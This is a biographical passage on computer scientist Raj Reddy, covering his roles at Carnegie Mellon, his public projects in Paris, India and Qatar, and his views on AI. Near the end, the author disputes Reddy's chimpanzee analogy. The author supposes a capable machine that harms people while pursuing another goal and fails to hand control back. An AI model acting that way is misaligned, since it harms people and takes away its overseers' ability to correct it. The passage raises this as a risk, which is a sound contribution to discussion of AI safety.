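Carnegie Mellon was the first university to offer a PhD in robotics, very probably in 1988, while Reddy was director. The encyclopedia article *Robotics Institute* gives that date. The Computer History Museum's profile, *Raj Reddy*, gives 1998, but this is probably a misprint, since the profile mentions the degree just before Reddy's appointment as dean in 1991.

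He stepped down in 1991 and chose Kanade to succeed him. Others contributed at least as much as Reddy to the institute's later growth. In 1994, for example, Whittaker and Dave Pahnos began talks with NASA that led to the National Robotics Engineering Center, a separate centre for turning research robots into working products. By 2004 the institute was a $50 million enterprise with some 300 faculty, students and staff. In 2018 Reddy put its budget at close to $100 million a year. He estimates that $5 million in 1979 was worth about $20 million in 2021. At that rate, $100 million is roughly $25 million in 1979 money, towards the lower end of the range he remembers asking Cyert for.

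### A school for computer science

Reddy told Hsu (2021), in *Oral History of Raj Reddy, Part 2 of 2*, that the university created the School of Computer Science in 1990, but the documents contradict this date. According to Spice (2014), in *Silver Anniversary*, Cyert informed the staff on 13 December 1988 and the university issued a press release on 3 January 1989.

Nico Habermann, who headed the computer science department, and Jordan, who had become provost, the university's chief academic officer, proposed the new school. Habermann became its first dean. Until then Reddy had run the Robotics Institute as a separate body reporting directly to the provost. Habermann asked if he would mind bringing it into the school, and Reddy agreed at once, though this meant giving up the institute's independence. The Center for Machine Translation joined too.

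Even as a student, Reddy wanted a broader definition of computer science than that of Newell, Simon and Perlis, who had described it as the study of computers and the phenomena that arise from them. He argued that engineering extends what people can do with their bodies, and that computing would extend everything they do with their minds. On that view, a school of computer science has as much reason to work on psychology, biology and music as on mathematics.

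According to the IEEE Computer Society's *A. Nico Habermann*, Habermann went on leave in 1991 to work at the National Science Foundation. Reddy became the school's second dean and held the post until 1999. The school he took over was small, with 33 faculty members, 185 graduate students and $39 million in sponsored research in 1989.

It also had a new undergraduate degree. Reddy told Hsu that the department had resisted one because it lacked the resources, then agreed under pressure from students in about 1991 or 1992. But Spice dates the programme to the academic year 1989–90, so it began under Habermann.

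### New units

Reddy's most distinctive work as dean was setting up new units, which he did without much consultation. The clearest example was the Human-Computer Interaction Institute, which studies how people use computers and which he dates to 1992 or 1993. The psychologist John Anderson and two associates were about to leave for the University of Colorado because they could not get the money and positions they wanted in their own department. The provost, Paul Christiano, called Reddy for help. Reddy was already planning the institute and gave the younger researchers posts in it. Another member, Sara Kiesler, came from the social sciences. Reddy recalls that she found people who used computers all the time became more solitary, a result that did not fit fully within either psychology or computer science.

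He told Hsu that he created the institute "singlehandedly" and asked nobody. He did take the formal step on his own, but the provost had brought him the problem and was unlikely to object.

Another colleague, Pradeep Khosla, had suggested to Hsu that Reddy needed separate centres because the computer science department could not do such work itself. Reddy said the department could have done it, but persuading everyone would have taken too long. He compared Carnegie Mellon with MIT, where computer science stayed joined to electrical engineering for decades. His method was quick because the university trusted deans to act first and answer for their mistakes later, but it also gave the faculty little say in what their school became.

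Reddy renamed the Center for Machine Translation the Language Technologies Institute and widened its field to include searching and summarising text. Its director was Jaime Carbonell, with whom Reddy had helped found the software company Carnegie Group. Carbonell still held the post in 2017, according to Campus Technology's *Carnegie Mellon Debuts Initiative to Combine Disparate AI Research* (2017). In the 1990s Reddy also set up a centre for automated learning and discovery under Tom Mitchell, which became the world's first Machine Learning Department after Reddy had stepped down.

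His role in software research was smaller. He told Markoff that he "kind of helped out" with the Institute for Software Research before Bill Scherlis took it over. His two interviews with Hsu leave it unclear whether the institute dates from Reddy's time as dean or from just after.

The record indicates that two or possibly three of the school's seven departments were created while Reddy was dean, though he told Hsu it was perhaps five. Human-computer interaction and the learning centre were new, and software research may have been. Computer science, robotics and machine translation (later renamed) predated his deanship, and computational biology came several years after he left. By 2013 the school had 284 faculty members and nearly 1,700 students, and its sponsored research had risen to $124 million.

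## Public projects, views on AI, honours and current roles

When Reddy stepped down as dean in 1999, he decided to leave the next papers on speech and vision to others and look for work with a larger effect on society. He told Hsu that he had not thought seriously about the social effects of his research before the 1990s. That is hard to reconcile with his first public project, which began around 1980 with a social purpose.

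### The Centre Mondial in Paris

The French journalist and politician Jean-Jacques Servan-Schreiber founded the Centre Mondial in 1981 to find out what computers could do for poor countries. Alan Kay, a computer scientist whom Reddy knew from Stanford, asked Reddy to join. Reddy had just taken on the Robotics Institute in Pittsburgh and could not move to Paris. He became the centre's unpaid chief scientist and flew there for about a week each month. Nicholas Negroponte ran the centre as secretary-general.

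The centre worked on schooling and medicine. In the medical project, a village would have a technician, a computer and the 30 or 40 drugs people there needed most often. The technician would measure the patient's heart rate and blood pressure and type in the symptoms, and the program would return a diagnosis. The staff built prototypes in Paris and sent some to Africa, mainly French-speaking Senegal. Reddy later visited and saw pupils using computers in class.

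Negroponte and Servan-Schreiber disagreed about what the centre should do, and Negroponte went home. Kay and the computer scientist Terry Winograd also left, worn down by French bureaucracy. Reddy stayed four or five years, and says he managed it because he didn't have to live there. The work in Senegal was also difficult, because personal computers had barely reached the market and someone had to deliver them, connect the monitors, train the teachers and keep the programs running. Reddy told Hsu that the work taught him how many details have to be worked out before an idea can be used. He gave no figures for pupils taught or patients treated, so the practical effect is unclear.

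### A library of every book

In 1973 or 1974 McCarthy suggested that, since students were already typing their theses on computers, universities should put them online. Reddy brought him to France to help set up a centre in Provence for digitising French books, but the plan was never fully realised. In the 1990s Reddy tried again at Carnegie Mellon with Jaime Carbonell, Michael Shamos and others. Their Universal Digital Library was meant to give everyone, anywhere, free access to every book, film, painting, newspaper and piece of music. The Million Book Project followed in 2001, with partners in China and India.

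Reddy estimates that publishers bring out about a million books a year, so even a complete million-book collection would hold only about one year's output. Copyright made the larger goal unreachable. Reddy gives the usual term as 50 years after the author's death, though in the United States and the European Union it is now generally 70. A library needs permission to put a copyrighted book online and often cannot find out who could give it, in which case the book is called an orphan work. Reddy estimates that only about 50,000 of each year's million titles sell more than a minimum number of copies, so copyright restricts access to many books that earn nobody any money.

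Reddy proposes that the government fund books and films as it funds roads. It would pay the creator an initial sum, open the work to everyone, and then pay more out of taxes over the next 5 to 20 years, depending on how often people used the work. This would make orphan works available, because nobody would have to find the author first. But it would pay most for works that are already popular, and someone would have to track what people read and watch.

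### The university for village students

In 2007 Reddy met the chief minister of Andhra Pradesh, the Indian state that now includes his home village. Reddy told the minister, who also came from a village, that many people as able as the two of them had never had the chance to leave their villages. The minister offered to back whatever Reddy proposed.

Rajiv Gandhi University of Knowledge Technologies opened in 2008 with 6,000 students. Students enter at about 15 for a six-year course that covers the last two years of school and four years of engineering. Tuition, food, housing, clothes, shoes and a laptop are free.

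Reddy thinks that national entrance examinations select the best-educated applicants, who are not always the most able. His university therefore admits students by rank within their own school. Suppose the best pupils at a city school score 96, 94, 93 and 91, and the best at a village school score 82, 75, 70 and 68. A university with four places that looks only at scores takes all four from the city. If it takes the top two from each school, it admits the pupils with 96, 94, 82 and 75. This is fair if the gap between the schools comes from teaching and money rather than ability. But the city pupil with 93 loses a place to someone with 75, and lecturers have to teach a class with very uneven preparation.

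Reddy had a precedent in California, where the state university admitted the top 4 per cent of each school's pupils and later, he was told, the top 9 per cent. He says those students struggled for six months to a year and then did about as well as the rest. His own university takes only 0.5 to 1 per cent of the state's pupils.

Reddy was surprised that more than half of the students were women. He put their share at 58 per cent when he spoke to Markoff in 2018 and 53 per cent when he spoke to Hsu in 2021. He attributes this to the university selecting pupils after the tenth grade, before many village girls drop out. These girls stop studying when they finish the local school, because their parents cannot afford college or fear for their safety. He estimates that at most 20 per cent of women continue their studies.

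The teaching plan failed. Reddy had assumed that thousands of top pupils with laptops and recorded lectures would teach themselves, but he told Markoff that he had been wrong. Some arrived anaemic, having never had three proper meals a day. Others were homesick and left, though their parents sent them back within a month. The classes were in English, and by his estimate half of the students, who had studied in Telugu, could not follow them. He might have foreseen this, because he had the same trouble at Loyola College in Madras, where he understood nothing his lecturers said for six months. The university had also hired its staff in a hurry, and many of them did not understand computer-based teaching.

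By 2021 at least four classes had graduated. Reddy says that many of these students are doing well and were the first in their families to attend college, but he gave neither interviewer a completion rate or job figures. An intake of 6,000 a year would fill a six-year course with 36,000 students, yet he put the total in 2018 at 18,000, so later intakes must have been smaller or many students must have left. A good test of the university would compare pupils who narrowly got in with those who narrowly missed. Without one, nobody can tell how much of the graduates' success is due to the university and how much to the ability that got them admitted.

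Reddy was the university's unpaid chancellor until 2019. He now proposes holding classes of 10 or 20 students in every village, with online lectures and older students as assistants. Students would live at home to reduce costs, since he calculates that a rural student costs twice as much to educate as one in a city. As evidence he cites the Learning XPRIZE, a $10 million competition to teach village children first-grade reading and arithmetic by computer alone, which two teams won. An engineering degree is much more demanding, and the university's experience suggests that students need teachers in the room. Reddy partly accepts this and would add volunteers.

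### Associations and government

In the late 1970s, American AI researchers had no annual conference of their own. The president of the Association for Computing Machinery had refused to sponsor a meeting that Feigenbaum wanted to hold in Hawaii, calling it a boondoggle. Reddy, who had just chaired the field's international conference, created the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) on his own initiative. He recruited Newell as its first president and Feigenbaum as its second, and served as president himself from 1987 to 1989.

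The first conference, at Stanford in 1980, made a lot of money from exhibitors. Reddy wanted free entry for students and a fee of no more than about $200 for everyone else. By 2018 the fee was around $1,000, and students paid half. Inflation explains some of the increase, since $200 in 1980 was worth roughly $600 in 2018, but not why students pay at all. Reddy blames himself for not writing his rules into a constitution binding later presidents.

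He also persuaded the computer scientist Edward Fredkin to offer a $100,000 prize for the first computer to beat the world chess champion. When IBM's Deep Blue did so in 1997, its builders received the prize, and Reddy and his colleagues gave medals to the programmers whose earlier chess programs had made the victory possible.

From 1999 to 2001, Reddy and Irving Wladawsky-Berger of IBM co-chaired the committee that advised the US president on information technology. Reddy argued for optical fibre to every home, carrying a gigabit per second. He told Markoff that the country could have had this long ago if the government had wanted it.

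He made a similar case for Africa in a feasibility study for the World Bank. He told Markoff that laying and equipping fibre there would cost about $10,000 a mile, and that 20,000 to 25,000 miles would link all the major cities for a billion dollars. At that rate the total would be only $200 million to $250 million, so he either misremembered a figure or left out other costs. He had also assumed there would be electricity, but learned that Ethiopia had no supply to run the equipment and that people there lived scattered across the country rather than in cities.

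The advisory post led to an invitation to Doha, where the Qatar Foundation wanted a college of computer science. Reddy brought Carnegie Mellon's provost there in 2001, and they reached an agreement in principle with Sheikha Moza bint Nasser, who chaired the foundation. The trustees worried about terrorism and about what would happen if the campus had to close. The president, the provost and the university's lawyer did most of the negotiating, and Reddy describes himself as a catalyst.

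### Nine-tenths of the work

Reddy gave his AAAI presidential address, "Foundations and Grand Challenges of Artificial Intelligence", in 1988. He gave his Turing Award lecture, "To Dream the Possible Dream", on 1 March 1995, and was similarly hopeful in interviews in 2018 and 2021.

Reddy expects machines to do 90 per cent of people's daily work and people to do the 10 per cent that machines cannot, which would make everyone ten times as productive. People would gain that much only if they spent no time on the machines' share. If checking the machines' work took a tenth of the time the whole job used to take, people would still spend a fifth of the original time and would be five times as productive.

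The arrangement also depends on a machine that can recognise when it is unsure and ask a person. Reddy told Markoff that general intelligence requires this ability. His 1964 vowel program lacked it, so it mistook a whistle for "ee". He would build such a machine from a million small recognisers, each specialised in one thing, because he thought a single giant network would cost too much. Developers have since mostly built large models that handle many tasks.

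Reddy has wavered on the future of jobs. In 2018 he said that half of all people would lose their jobs, and he favoured paying everyone a basic income of $30,000 a year. This would cost about $10 trillion a year for some 330 million Americans, or half of the country's annual output at the time. He was calmer in 2021, when he told Hsu that farming had once occupied 95 per cent of people and now occupied 4 per cent, and that the rest had found other things to do.

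### Speech for people who cannot read

Reddy's strongest hope for AI comes from his own field. He estimates that two to three billion people cannot read, or cannot follow a whole paragraph, and so get little from the internet. Many others can read, but not in English. He told Hsu that the Hindi Wikipedia had about 120,000 articles, against 8 million in English.

A speech translator would turn spoken words into text, translate the text and read the result aloud. Microsoft's Rick Rashid demonstrated this from English to Chinese in 2012. In 2021, Reddy thought that any film or book could be available in any language within 5 to 20 years, depending on how much money people invested.

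The main obstacle is a lack of data. Reddy estimates that a system needs about 100,000 hours of speech and 100 million words of text in both languages, and speakers of the languages with the least recorded material often need the most help. Errors also accumulate. If the first step gets 95 per cent of sentences right and the second 90 per cent, only about 86 per cent come through both correctly, and a listener who cannot read has no text to check. Reddy proposes a system that asks a question when it has not understood.

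### Privacy, misuse and control

"I believe artificial intelligence can be used to create a humane society," Reddy says in the Computer History Museum's profile, *Raj Reddy*. He told Markoff that he wants governments to give a smartphone to everyone who cannot afford one, and computers to use the phones' locations to spot trouble, such as a long queue that forms every day at a water tap. He admits that present methods of hiding people's identities are not good enough, and wants the chance of identifying anyone to be one in a billion. He would include only people who agree to take part, though a poor person offered a free phone in return for being tracked is not in a strong position to refuse.

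When people raise the misuse of AI, Reddy repeats an argument he heard from Newell or Simon: any science can do harm, but knowledge is better than ignorance, and a country that holds back may be caught unprepared by one that does not. In 2021 he added that scientists should refuse work they can see will cause harm, and should speak out against harmful uses they failed to foresee and help disable them. He worries most that a small group whose technology gives them superhuman abilities could shut down the internet and the power grid. He hopes antitrust law and government security teams would stop them.

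Reddy does not expect machines themselves to take over. When Markoff asked him about warnings from Stephen Hawking, Bill Gates, Elon Musk and the computer scientist Stuart Russell about machines hostile to humanity, Reddy replied that he is not hostile to chimpanzees. He mostly leaves them alone, though he might swat one that bothered him, and he expects superior intelligences to coexist with people in the same way.

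The comparison weakens Reddy's argument. Chimpanzees are endangered, largely because people hunt them and clear their forests, and few of those people bear them any ill will. A more capable machine could likewise harm people without ill will while pursuing some other goal, and they might be no more able to stop it than chimpanzees are to stop a logging company. Reddy's plan for sharing work avoids this only if the machine reliably hands control back when it should, and nobody yet knows how to guarantee that.

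### Honours

Carnegie Mellon University lists most of Reddy's honours. Besides the Turing Award, the main ones are:

| Year | Honour | What it recognises |
|---|---|---|
| 1984 | Legion of Honour (France) | His work at the Centre Mondial, by his account |
| 2001 | Padma Bhushan (India) | Distinguished service of a high order |
| 2004 | Okawa Prize (Japan) | Work in information and telecommunications |
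| 2005 | Honda Prize (Japan) | Technology that serves both people and the environment |
| 2006 | Vannevar Bush Award (US) | Lifelong public service in science and technology |
| 2008 | IEEE Flanagan Award | Speech recognition, language understanding and machine intelligence |
| 2021 | Computer History Museum Fellow | AI, robotics and computer science education |

Reddy thinks the French medal should have gone to the whole team in Paris, and says he got it because he was the one who stayed. Speech Technology's *Speech Pioneer Raj Reddy to Be Honored by IEEE* credits him with developing Hearsay, Harpy and Dragon, which is too generous because Dragon was James Baker's idea.

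### Posts in late 2026

Reddy turned 89 in June 2026 and attended that year's AAAI conference. He is the Moza Bint Nasser University Professor of Computer Science and Robotics at Carnegie Mellon, a chair named after the Qatari sheikha he met in Doha. He has been a University Professor, the highest academic rank there, since 1984. He also chairs the governing council of the International Institute of Information Technology in Hyderabad, India, where he was the founding chairman.

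The computer science school Reddy once led at Carnegie Mellon is now named after Ken Griffin. Hollingsworth (2026), in *Hedge fund CEO Ken Griffin gives record $3B to Carnegie Mellon*, reported on 30 September that $2 billion of the gift was for a campus in Miami, and that the university would split the rest equally between the school, which would take Griffin's name, and other projects in Pittsburgh. The school's share is $500 million, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *$500M Gift Will Fuel Next Era of Computer Science at Carnegie Mellon* (2026), about four times its sponsored research in 2013. The school was using the new name by 18 November, when Wein (2026), in *Obituary*, a notice on its website, listed a press contact at the "Kenneth C. Griffin School of Computer Science".
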